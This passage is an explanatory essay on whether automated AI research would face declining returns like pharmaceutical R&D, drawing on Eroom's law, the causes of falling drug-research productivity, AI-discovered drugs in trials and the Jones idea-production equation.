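# Whether automated AI research would face declining returns like pharmaceutical R&amp;D

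## The argument from drug research to AI research

Pharmaceutical research and development (R&D) is the work of finding new medicines and testing them until a regulator allows their sale. Between 1950 and 2010, its tools improved enormously and companies spent far more on it, yet each dollar produced fewer new drugs. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do part of the work of building better AI systems, and people have speculated since the 1960s that this process could become a runaway feedback loop. Sceptics expect AI research to follow the pharmaceutical pattern instead, because they think research gets harder as it progresses and that automating it will not change this.

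Drug research became much less productive even as its tools improved greatly. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, list several of these improvements. Combinatorial chemistry, a way of making many related compounds at once, raised the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. The labour of working out a protein's three-dimensional structure with X-rays fell at least a thousandfold over fifty years. Yet the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry R&D fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, according to Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, in contrast to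 Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

### What AI researchers do

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers in a training run, in which computers process an enormous body of text and other data and gradually adjust the numbers to improve the outputs. AI research is largely the search for better ways to build and train these networks, such as a different layout, a new training procedure or better data. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether an idea will work, so they write code to test it on a small model. The ideas that do well in these tests go into the next large training run.

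*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, divides this work between two jobs. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets.

AI research depends on computing as well as people. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies use most of their R&D computing to produce data and do internal research, and only the remainder for final training runs. Research effort in AI is therefore the combined quantity of researchers, equipment and computing that the field puts into research in a given period, and counting only researchers would miss much of it.

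One useful measure of what the effort achieves is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 for one fixed target, predicting text as accurately as the 2019 language model GPT-2. That is a doubling about every nine months. This progress is very fast, but the figure alone does not show whether AI research is getting harder, because the effort behind it also grew.

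### Automation and the intelligence explosion

Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research, up to full automation, where AI systems drive the whole process. The examples given at the workshop involved much less automation than that. One successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading AI company was using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

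Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, judged in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that by May 2026 everything needed to automate the engineering side of AI research was available. He was less sure about automating the creative side, which he thought depended on whether models kept improving as they grew.

The idea that such a process could keep accelerating comes from the early computer scientist I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

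Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a more mechanical version. Once AI can do all of AI research, better algorithms let more AI researchers run on the same computers, and those researchers find still better algorithms. A loop like this, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, is usually called recursive self-improvement.

Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. A machine may be able to design a better machine and still need twice as long for the next improvement of the same size, and twice as long again for the one after that. Cunningham and colleagues write that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of an essential input. Drug research matters to the debate because it looks like a case where ideas did become harder to find.

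### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, has fallen in drug research and in other fields, despite better tools.
2. The cause lies in research as such, and not in the circumstances of one industry.
3. AI research shares that cause.
4. Automated researchers cannot outrun it.

Therefore AI self-improvement slows down instead of running away.

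In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow ever faster until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. One is falling research productivity, and his examples are drugs, crops and computer chips. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The first fish are near the surface and easily fooled, but the remaining ones are deeper and shrewder, so a catch that once took minutes takes days. Economists call this effect "fishing out".

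The fall in research productivity (premise 1) is the easiest step to grant. It depends on measures that mean roughly the same thing from one decade to the next, and drug data are imperfect here because, as Scannell warns, an FDA approval today is not equivalent to one in the 1960s. But a hundredfold fall leaves a lot of room for error, and several financial measures of drug R&D also declined, though later. However, the historical record cannot support extreme odds against runaway self-improvement in AI, because it includes no field whose discoveries could improve and multiply its researchers, which is the feature in dispute. From the New World's *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* infers such odds anyway. It asserts that every research field in history has reached diminishing returns, and concludes that the chance of runaway self-improvement is far below 0.01%.

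Premise 2, that the cause lies in research as such, requires fishing out, or something equally general, to explain most of the fall. Thorstad interprets Scannell's drug figures that way, but Scannell largely does not. He emphasises the growing stock of cheap generic drugs, which new medicines must compete with and which pushes companies towards diseases they understand poorly. On his account, returns in a well-served area of medicine can be low "even if the ideas themselves have not become harder to find". If he is right, the hundredfold fall in drug research is weaker evidence for the general rule than it appears, and the rule needs more support from other fields.

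Premise 3 applies the rule to AI. Thorstad's evidence comes mainly from chips, where he cites an economic estimate that research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips matter to AI, but designing a smaller transistor and finding a better training procedure are different problems, and they may not get harder at the same rate. Thorstad also considers whether artificial researchers might escape what slows human ones down. He concedes that humans must master an ever larger body of knowledge before they can add to it, and that machines are good at holding large bodies of knowledge. But he replies that fishing out is "a feature of problems, not agents", so the easy discoveries already made are gone for artificial researchers too. That seems right, but it leaves open how fast the remaining easy discoveries will run out and how many artificial researchers there will be.

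Those two rates decide whether automated researchers can outrun the decline (premise 4). The history of drugs is little help here, because new drugs don't do drug research, whereas AI systems could do AI research. From the New World objects that such feedback is common. Sciences invent microscopes and particle accelerators that speed up science, and companies reinvest their profits, yet returns still diminish. This objection works against the claim that a feedback loop alone is enough to produce an explosion, but it is weaker against full automation. A microscope makes biologists more productive, but they remain scarce, whereas an AI system that can do the whole job adds to the supply of researchers.

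Thorstad defends the premise by arguing that even a small rate of decline becomes very large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement. This is true, but the supply of researchers compounds over the same rounds. He grants that the decline may not seriously hinder short steps beyond current knowledge, and that many defenders of an intelligence explosion already include it in their models. The two sides disagree about how large the decline is relative to the feedback from AI improving itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical estimates that the feedback could outweigh the decline. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential, because each added agent brings more repetition and friction. Cunningham and colleagues make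 a rough calculation that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

### Falling productivity, slowing progress and weak loops

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three claims as one: that research productivity is falling, that progress is slowing, and that a feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. A hypothetical field shows how these claims differ. It starts with a thousand researchers and improves a technology by 10% a year. Each further 10% is harder to achieve, and the field keeps its pace only because its workforce doubles every decade.

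| Year | Researchers | Progress per year | Progress per year for each 1,000 researchers | Level of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 10% | 5% | 2.6 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 10% | 2.5% | 6.7 |
| 30 | 8,000 | 10% | 1.25% | 17.4 |

After thirty years, a researcher achieves an eighth of what a researcher achieved at the start, but someone who looked only at the technology would notice nothing wrong. Real industries have followed this pattern. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going through the eighteenfold fall in research productivity by adding vastly more people and money. Drug approvals did not decline either, but spending per drug rose. Scannell reports that approvals moved between 20 and 30 a year until around 2010 and have roughly doubled since.

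Progress slows when effort stops growing fast enough. Suppose the invented field freezes hiring in year 10, at 2,000 people, and assume for simplicity that doubling the researchers always doubles the progress. About fourteen years later, the pace has dropped to about 5% a year, and it keeps falling, although the technology never stops improving. Such slowing has happened in agriculture. According to Thorstad, developed countries raised their inflation-adjusted spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

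A loop can sustain itself despite declining returns. Suppose the technology in the table is an AI system that takes over the research in year 10, and each doubling of its level doubles the number of researchers it can supply. Keeping progress at 10% a year requires doubling the number of researchers every decade. At that pace, the technology improves 2.6-fold in a decade, so it supplies 2.6 times as many researchers. That is more than the field needs, so progress speeds up even though research productivity continues to fall.

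Now change one number. A second field also doubles its workforce every decade, but gets only 5% a year for it. Its technology improves 1.6-fold in a decade, so after automation it supplies 1.6 times as many researchers where it needs twice as many, and progress slows. Research productivity halved every decade in both fields before automation. They differ in how much improvement each doubling of effort bought, and that difference puts them on opposite sides of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or physical computing. (The example is generous to both, since it leaves out the computing that experiments need, and better algorithms do not build new chips.)

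El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, does not make this distinction. As part of his argument against an intelligence explosion, he compares the growth in annual AI R&D spending, from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, with shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Those gains were 16.1 points in 2021 and 3.6 in 2025. MMLU is a poor measure of progress because a model that already answers most of the questions correctly has few points left to gain. But even if AI research productivity did fall over those years, while people still did most of the research, his conclusion would not follow, because productivity also fell in both invented fields and one of them took off.

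## What fell in drug research, and why

### Eroom's law

Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst, and his colleagues introduced Eroom's law in a 2012 article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. It states that the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of R&D halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. "New drugs" here means new active substances, whether small chemical molecules or biologics, which companies make with living cells. The R&D figure covers the whole industry, including spending on drugs that failed.

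At one halving every nine years, the number of drugs approved per billion dollars of R&D spending halved about 6.7 times in sixty years (60 ÷ 9), which is roughly the hundredfold fall. That number fell about 7.4% a year (2^(−1/9) ≈ 0.926), so R&D spending per approved drug rose about 8% a year after inflation.

Yearly approvals held steady over this period, so almost all of the fall came from growth in spending, which must have risen about a hundredfold in real terms.

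*Journal Club* (Pande, Richardson and Conde, 2020) notes that the decline stopped at about the point where the 2012 article's data ended. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell told Lubroth that approvals per billion dollars have "bumped around flat" since 2010. Approvals roughly doubled over those years, so spending must have roughly doubled too.

Rare diseases account for part of the change. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) linked the extra approvals to a drop in the number of patients eligible for each new drug. Many rare diseases come from a fault in a single gene, so researchers can find the patients with a genetic test and reproduce the fault in cells or animals. Those laboratory models predict fairly well what a drug will do in people. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases, where single faults matter less.

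Subsidies also favour rare diseases. The US Orphan Drug Act gives companies a period of exclusive sales, a tax credit for clinical testing and a fee waiver, and Santoro (2026) credits it with more than 650 treatments. But Congress passed the Act in 1983, so it alone cannot explain a turn in 2010.

### Measuring the decline

Investors judge the same research by its profits. One measure is return on equity, a year's net profit divided by the owners' capital in the business. Scannell counts R&D spending as part of that capital, as accountants do with the cost of a factory. Because drug companies invest mainly in R&D, this adjusted return on equity approximates the return on research. It has fallen since about 2000 and is now close to what other industries earn. Two estimates of the interest rate that companies in effect earn on R&D, one from published accounts and one from internal project data,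 also declined.

In the early 1960s, the industry's net income was about twice its R&D spending, whereas today it spends more on R&D than it earns in net income. Scannell told Lubroth that recent returns were probably below the cost of capital, the return investors require. GLP-1s, the new obesity and diabetes drugs, may have raised returns slightly in the last year or two.

Approvals per dollar and financial returns did not move together. Eroom's law implies that approvals per dollar fell nearly fiftyfold between 1950 and 2000, yet investors did very well because profits grew along with costs. After 2010, approvals per dollar levelled off while financial returns stayed poor. Approvals per dollar is the better guide to whether research became harder, because a company can increase its returns by raising a drug's price, even if the drug was no easier to discover.

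Counting new drugs is still a flawed measure of output because it gives a drug that transforms treatment the same weight as one that barely improves on what came before, and most new drugs offer only marginal gains. Healthy years of life gained would be a better measure, but nobody can calculate them precisely because doctors keep learning how best to use a drug for years or even decades after its approval.

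Dollars are also an imperfect measure of research effort. Adjusting for inflation removes the general rise in prices, but trial costs may rise faster. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) cites Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, who said that contract research firms, inefficiency and regulation inflate the cost of later trials. Where that happens, a dollar buys less research, and the measured fall overstates how much harder discovery became. This is one reason economists often convert research spending into an equivalent number of researchers.

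The delay between spending and approval need not distort the measured rate of decline. A company pays for a drug over the ten to fifteen years before approval, when budgets are smaller than in the year of approval, so dividing a year's approvals by that year's spending makes each drug look too expensive. But if spending grows at a steady 8% a year, the cost is overstated by the same proportion every year, and the rate of decline is unaffected.

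Counting approved drugs makes the long fall look too steep, because regulators now demand more evidence and a modern approval represents more work than an old one. It probably also makes the flat stretch since 2010 look too good, because many of the newer drugs can help only a small number of people. Counting eligible patients instead might turn that flat stretch back into a decline.

### Four proposed causes

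The 2012 article proposed four causes. Scannell told Lubroth that he still considers them broadly correct for 1950 to 2010, though he would now describe some differently.

"Better than the Beatles" refers to the competition new drugs face from cheap older ones. Songwriters would face similar competition if every new song had to beat the Beatles, the Beatles' records were free and nobody ever tired of them. When a drug's patent expires, other manufacturers sell generic copies that work as well as the original, often at about 10% of the branded price. Since the 1980s, health systems have increasingly used generics before paying for anything newer, and the generic share of US prescriptions has risen from about a third in 1994 to more than 90% today. Companies launched nearly all of today's antibiotics before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s, so a new drug in either area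 has to be much better than older drugs that cost very little.

"The cautious regulator" refers to rising safety demands. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thousands of children were born with severe defects because their mothers had taken the sedative thalidomide during pregnancy. The US Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver–Harris Amendment, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Later scandals led to further requirements, and regulators rarely dropped the old ones. Each requirement raises costs or lowers the odds of approval.

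Scannell would now rename this cause, because he thinks regulators mostly reflect what society expects of them. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers treated many patients as "experimental material". He suspects this was extremely productive but doubts many people would want to go back to it.

"Throw money at it" is the habit of answering problems with more money and staff. Companies could afford this until about 2000 because returns were high, and a big budget also signalled status. Spending rose without a matching rise in approvals. Scannell thinks the habit has weakened since returns fell, but a similar one survives in cancer research. High US prices for cancer drugs have attracted so much capital that many candidates compete for a limited set of targets, the molecules in the body that drugs act on. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials on the basis of laboratory models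 that, in Scannell's words, "nearly everyone involved believes to be inadequate".

The same crowding appears across the industry. *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) cites an analysis by Daphne Koller, founder of the drug company insitro. She found that about a quarter of the drug–target pairs in development in 2024 involved only 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. The number of drugs in development had nearly doubled over the previous decade, while the number of new targets entering development each year had fallen sharply. Developing a fiftieth drug for the same target raises R&D spending but is unlikely to improve medicine much.

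The fourth cause, the "basic research–brute force bias", is the overrating of molecular biology and mass screening. Scannell's example is the work of James Black, who helped develop beta blockers, a class of heart drug, in the 1960s. Scannell recalls that Black's team tested compounds on pieces of beating guinea pig heart. In the early 1970s, Black worked on drugs that reduce stomach acid, and his team tested some in live animals. Each test showed how strongly a compound worked, how the animal's body handled it and what side effects it had. The work was slow and covered very few compounds, but the team learned a lot about each one.

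By the 1980s and 1990s, companies had settled on a faster method. They picked a single protein as the target, screened large collections of compounds for those that bound to it most tightly, and left the rest of the biology for later. This often produced compounds that bound well but had other important flaws, which more realistic tests revealed too late for chemists to fix. The method also cannot find drugs like metformin, a diabetes medicine with no single clear target.

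The evidence for this cause is that the share of drugs succeeding in clinical trials stayed flat for fifty years while molecular tools improved enormously. Finding a compound that binds to a target is only a small part of finding a drug. Shaywitz notes that public databases list more than a million compounds known to bind to biological targets, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. Scannell's calculations suggest that making a test slightly more accurate can help as much as screening a hundred times more compounds.

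### Exhausted opportunities and abandoned methods

Scannell broadly divides explanations for the decline into those in which opportunities ran out and those in which researchers gave up productive methods for less productive ones. He lists untreated diseases, unused biological mechanisms and unexplored kinds of chemical as opportunities that might run out. The clearest example of an abandoned method is the free experimentation on patients in the 1950s and 1960s.

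Cheap generics connect the two. When a laboratory model predicts human results well, as animal models do for bacterial infections and high blood pressure, researchers use it to find drugs that work. Once the patents on those drugs expire, the drugs become cheap, so another drug for the same disease has little commercial value. The model is still accurate, but companies have no more use for it and move on to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which the models are poor.

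Poor models stay in use much longer than good ones because they rarely lead to an effective drug that would make them redundant, and often nothing better is available. Good models drop out of use once they succeed, so the average quality of the models in commercial use can fall even if no individual model gets worse. Generics keep this process from reversing, because new ones are continually added and old ones remain available.

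Companies could in principle escape this problem by inventing better disease models, but they have little reason to pay for them. Once an early human trial shows that a target is promising, competitors can make their own drugs for it without paying for the model that identified it. Patents protect new molecules much better than they protect that kind of knowledge, so companies invest heavily in chemistry. Academics also have little incentive to improve the models, because checking whether a mouse model matches the human disease is tedious and rarely leads to a prestigious publication.

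### How much of the decline is fishing out

Declining returns in drug research suggest that AI research would face the same only if some of the causes apply to research in general. One way to look for such causes is to ask which ones would remain in a field without patents, drug prices or regulators.

| Cause | Main source | Would it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Competition from cheap older drugs | Markets, with some fishing out | Partly, because the most treatable diseases would still have gone first |
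| Rising safety demands | Regulation and public expectations, because the tests use people | Mostly not |
| Adding money and staff | Company habits and investors' hopes | Only where many teams chase the same prize |
| Overrated molecular screening | Laboratory tests that predict human results poorly | Yes, wherever the cheap test is a poor guide to the real one |

Scannell doubts that opportunities are running out overall. He argues that the number of possible compounds is practically infinite and that many biological targets remain unused. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many discoveries can remain after the easy ones have been made. Scannell himself describes this happening with whole diseases, since companies dealt with the tractable ones first and some of the rest may not be treatable with drugs at all.

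Competition from older drugs is harder to classify. Chemists today have better tools than their predecessors and could probably find another drug as good as a 1980s antidepressant, but hardly anyone would pay for it. Every field compares new work with the best existing work, so this is partly the ordinary difficulty of making progress, but it is worse in medicine for two reasons. A new drug may cost ten times as much as the generic, so a slightly better drug is a poor buy. A new drug also usually replaces the old one instead of building on it. In fields where improvements add up and cost little to adopt, even a small gain over the previous best is worth having.

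Eroom's law implies a tenfold fall in approvals per dollar between 1950 and 1980 and another tenfold fall between 1980 and 2010. Health systems began to favour generics only in the 1980s, so competition from older drugs mostly explains the later fall. New drugs had to compete with older ones before then too, but the price gap was smaller. Tighter rules and the end of free experimentation on patients fit the earlier decades better, although the decline began before the 1962 amendment. None of the four causes clearly explains the whole sixty years on its own.

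Testing in humans makes the other causes worse. Scannell told Lubroth that about 90% of projects fail in people, although the drugs presumably worked in animals and cells earlier. If a cheap laboratory test could predict the outcome, few bad drugs would reach the expensive trials, strict safety rules would cost much less, and screening millions of compounds would be worthwhile. No such test exists for most of the remaining diseases, so companies can learn whether a drug works only by giving it to patients and waiting.

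Nobody has worked out how much of the hundredfold fall each cause explains, and Scannell complains that the literature lists many causes without ranking them properly. Some of the fall very probably happened because the easier discoveries had already been made, but a large part seems to come from prices, rules and the difficulty of predicting what a drug will do in a human body.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

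AI is the latest in a long series of tools that researchers hoped would make drug discovery more productive. Earlier ones, such as gene sequencing and mass screening, did not raise the number of drugs approved per dollar spent. Primack and Rychlewski report that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but it is not yet clear whether AI will raise approvals per dollar.

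AI tools have clearly sped up the early work. Insilico Medicine says that once it has picked a target, it needs only about a year and a half and $2.6 million to produce a compound that can enter safety testing. Santoro says the same work traditionally took four to six years. Another company, Absci, can design a working antibody by testing fewer than a hundred candidates, whereas older methods screened millions of compounds.

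The next step is trials in people, which have three phases. The table combines the usual pass rates with Santoro's figures for AI-discovered drugs and for average costs. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) takes the usual pass rates from the FDA.

| Phase | Participants | What it tests | Usual share that pass | AI-discovered drugs that pass | Average cost of a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
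| 1 | 20 to 100 | Safety and dose | About 70% | 80–90% | $4 million |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Whether the drug seems to work | About 33% | About 40% | $13 million |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Benefit and safety on a larger scale | 25–30% | Too few results | $20 million, often far more |

The AI figures come from a Boston Consulting Group analysis of only about two dozen molecules. The group compared their phase 1 results with a historical pass rate of about half and concluded that an AI-discovered drug's overall chance of reaching the market had roughly doubled, from 5–10% to 9–18%. Nearly all of that gain comes from phase 1, because the analysts found no clear advantage in phase 2 and assumed ordinary results in phase 3. The phase 1 advantage is much smaller when compared with the FDA's usual pass rate of 70%. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*,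 also warns that this advantage may not hold up in later testing.

Even a large advantage in phase 1 saves little money. Suppose that half of all candidates pass phase 1, 40% of those pass phase 2 and half of the remainder pass phase 3. One successful drug then requires ten phase 1 trials, five phase 2 trials and two phase 3 trials. At the average costs in the table, that comes to $145 million. (Bringing a drug to market costs about $2.6 billion by Santoro's figure, which covers much more, so only the proportions matter here.)

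If the phase 1 pass rate rose from 50% to 85%, one success would take about six phase 1 trials instead of ten, but still five phase 2 trials and two phase 3 trials. The cost per success would fall by only 11%, although each candidate's chance of success would rise by 70%. Raising the phase 2 pass rate by the same proportion, from 40% to 68%, would cut the cost by 30%, because each success would need fewer trials in both of the first two phases.

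In a 2026 article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Andreas Bender and colleagues, including Shaywitz and Scannell, reached a similar conclusion from their own model. They found that better clinical success, especially around phase 2, would help more than an equivalent improvement elsewhere. Yet much of the work on AI concerns the earlier search for compounds, where data are plentiful. Bender and his colleagues called the evidence of clinical benefit so far "disappointingly limited".

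Santoro's explanation is that a drug can fail because either the molecule or the biological idea behind it is wrong, and AI has mostly helped with the molecule. Chemistry has well-understood rules and huge amounts of data, while data on what causes disease are sparse and noisy. An experiment can also give a different result in another laboratory for reasons nobody noticed. Shaywitz adds that a drug can fail in phase 2 even if its target was right, because too little of the drug reached the right tissue or the company ran the trial badly.

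Individual AI-discovered drugs have had mixed results. Insilico's rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs, had positive mid-stage results in 2025. That year, Recursion, another prominent AI drug company, dropped its leading AI-discovered drug after early signs of benefit did not last. A candidate that Verge Genomics identified with AI for the nerve disease ALS never got beyond an early-stage trial.

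The strongest results so far came in 2026 from zasocitinib, a daily pill that Takeda is developing for the skin disease psoriasis. In two phase 3 trials against a placebo, it cleared difficult areas such as the scalp, nails and palms at high rates (Everson, 2026, *Takeda's zasocitinib shows high rates of skin clearance*). It also beat Sotyktu, a rival pill from Bristol Myers Squibb, in a direct comparison (Gardner, June 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 14% on Sotyktu (pharmaphorum, 2026, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*). The FDA should decide whether to approve zasocitinib by mid-March 2027. As of November 18, 2026, it had not approved any AI-discovered drug.

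Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is disputed. The company Nimbus found it with physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, and AIAIAI.FYI notes that the field has no agreed standard for the label. Zasocitinib blocks the protein TYK2, as the earlier drug Sotyktu did, so Takeda began its phase 3 trials knowing that blocking TYK2 could treat psoriasis. The result is good evidence that computation can produce a better molecule for a proven target, but little evidence about whether it can find new targets. The trials still needed nearly 3,000 patients.

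Merck and Moderna used AI differently in a phase 3 cancer trial, to choose tumour targets for each patient's treatment. Doctors gave the treatment alongside the existing drug Keytruda, and the companies announced that the trial had met its goals for keeping the cancer from returning or spreading. Primack and Rychlewski regard this use of AI more as a way of making decisions for individual patients than as drug development in general, but AI did contribute to a treatment that passed a late-stage trial.

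Cheaper discovery could even lower the industry's productivity for a time. According to *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026), the biotech investor Bruce Booth expects AI to worsen the industry's productivity problem by producing an abundance of drug candidates. Pearlman compares phase 2 to a slow toll booth fed by seven lanes of traffic, where a faster car gets through no sooner. If companies use AI mainly to send more candidates into trials, and those candidates fail as often as before, spending will rise at least as fast as approvals.

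Scannell is more hopeful about companies that start with a realistic biological test and then use AI to run it on a larger scale. Feeding AI with data from poor models, he told Lubroth, "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He also warns against judging too early, using a comparison from Shaywitz. American factories adopted electricity quickly, but at first they replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. The big gains came over the next twenty or thirty years, as owners rebuilt their factories to deliver power to each workstation. Scannell suspects that many self-described AI-native drug companies are still adding AI to old ways of working instead of redesigning the work around it.

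## Fishing out, standing on shoulders and stepping on toes

Fishing out makes later discoveries harder, but earlier discoveries can also make them easier by supplying knowledge and tools. Economists combine these two effects in one equation with a third, the duplicated work that occurs when many people do research at once. Most attempts to measure whether research is getting harder start from this equation, as do many models of AI systems improving themselves.

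### The Jones equation

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer modelled growth on the assumption that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Doubling the researchers would then double the growth rate for good. Another economist, Charles Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this. US productivity growth has been stable or even declining since the 1930s while the number of researchers has grown considerably, as Jones (2021) shows in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. His alternative was:

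growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or, in AI research, algorithmic efficiency. Its growth rate is its percentage improvement per year. E is research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the percentage by which progress speeds up when effort rises by one percent at a given moment. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. The gain is smaller when researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes". Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, illustrate this with the saying that nine women can't make a baby in a month. Jones also allows λ to exceed 1, in which case extra researchers make the others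 more productive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses one such estimate, 1.40.

The exponent β (beta) is the percentage by which the growth rate falls, at constant effort, each time the technology improves by one percent. If β is 1, a technology that has doubled grows half as fast as before for the same effort.

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort. It can fall because the technology has advanced, if β is above zero, or because the field has become more crowded, if λ is below 1. Suppose a field raises its effort a hundredfold, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0. Its research productivity falls tenfold, even though ideas have not become harder to find. But the field also progresses ten times as fast as before, so crowding of this kind cannot explain a field where effort rose sharply and output stayed flat.

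### Whether past discoveries help or hinder

Multiplying both sides of the equation by A gives an equivalent form:

amount added to A per year = θ × E^λ × A^φ, where φ = 1 − β

This version is about absolute gains instead of percentages, and the sign of φ (phi) shows whether past discoveries help or hinder new ones. As knowledge accumulates, researchers achieve more per year if φ is above zero, which is called "standing on shoulders", and less if it is below zero. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) illustrates the negative case with a fishing pond, as Thorstad does.

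The table compares four invented fields. Each starts at level 100 and gains 10 units in the first year, and research effort stays constant throughout. The fields differ greatly by the time they reach level 400.

| β | φ | Units gained per year at level 400 | Growth per year at level 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 5% |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 10% |

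When β is above 1, fishing out dominates and even the absolute gains shrink. Jones puts β at about 3 for the US economy as a whole if λ is 1. Drug approvals also seem to have a β above 1. The yearly number of approvals is an absolute gain, and it stayed flat while real spending rose about a hundredfold. This requires a φ below zero unless λ is close to zero.

When β is between 0 and 1, past ideas help, but too little to keep the growth rate constant without increasing research effort. Computer chips are the best-known case, with a β of about 0.2 on Jones's figures. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold fall in research productivity for chips, but the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period, so each doubling took only about 15% more research effort than the one before. A large fall in research productivity is therefore little evidence about β unless we also know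 how far the technology advanced.

When β is exactly 0, constant research effort produces constant exponential growth, as in Romer's model. Past ideas then help enough that each year's gain is proportional to the level of technology.

Some authors, including Ord (2026) in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, use "fishing out" as the name for β itself. The name is misleading because β is a net effect and can be positive in a field with no fishing out. The field with a β of 1 gains 10 units every year at both level 100 and level 400, so its discoveries are not getting harder in any ordinary sense. Its growth rate falls only because 10 units is a smaller share of 400 than of 100.

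Real fields usually have both effects. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and can't make again: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. But AI researchers also inherit their predecessors' code, datasets and trained models, and the benefit depends partly on how much of this they can absorb. A β measured on human researchers includes the effect of human limits on absorbing earlier work, so it may be different for machines.

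### Returns as a ratio of growth rates

Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, r, which can be estimated without knowing either exponent. If a technology improves at a steady percentage rate, the left side of Jones's equation is constant, so the right side must be constant too. Growing effort pushes the right side up by λ times the growth rate of effort. The advancing technology pulls it down by β times its own growth rate. For the two to cancel:

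λ × growth rate of effort = β × growth rate of technology

Rearranging gives r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of effort.

The invented field that doubles its researchers every decade, or about 7.2% a year, improves its technology by 10% a year, so its r is 10 ÷ 7.2, or about 1.4. Each doubling of research effort produces 1.4 doublings of the technology, which is the 2.6-fold improvement per decade in the earlier table. The field that improved by only 5% a year with the same hiring has an r of about 0.7. If effort has grown at a steady rate for a long time, cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort does, so r is also the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative effort doubles.

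*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method and recommends it only for rough estimates. It works best when effort and technology both grow at steady rates, and can be badly wrong otherwise. If a field stops hiring, its effort stops growing but its technology keeps improving for years, so the ratio becomes infinite even though nothing about the research has changed. Just after a hiring boom, the ratio is too low because the technology has not caught up. Technology takes longer to catch up when λ is small, and the paper warns that the method can mislead in that case.

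### Why λ and β are hard to separate

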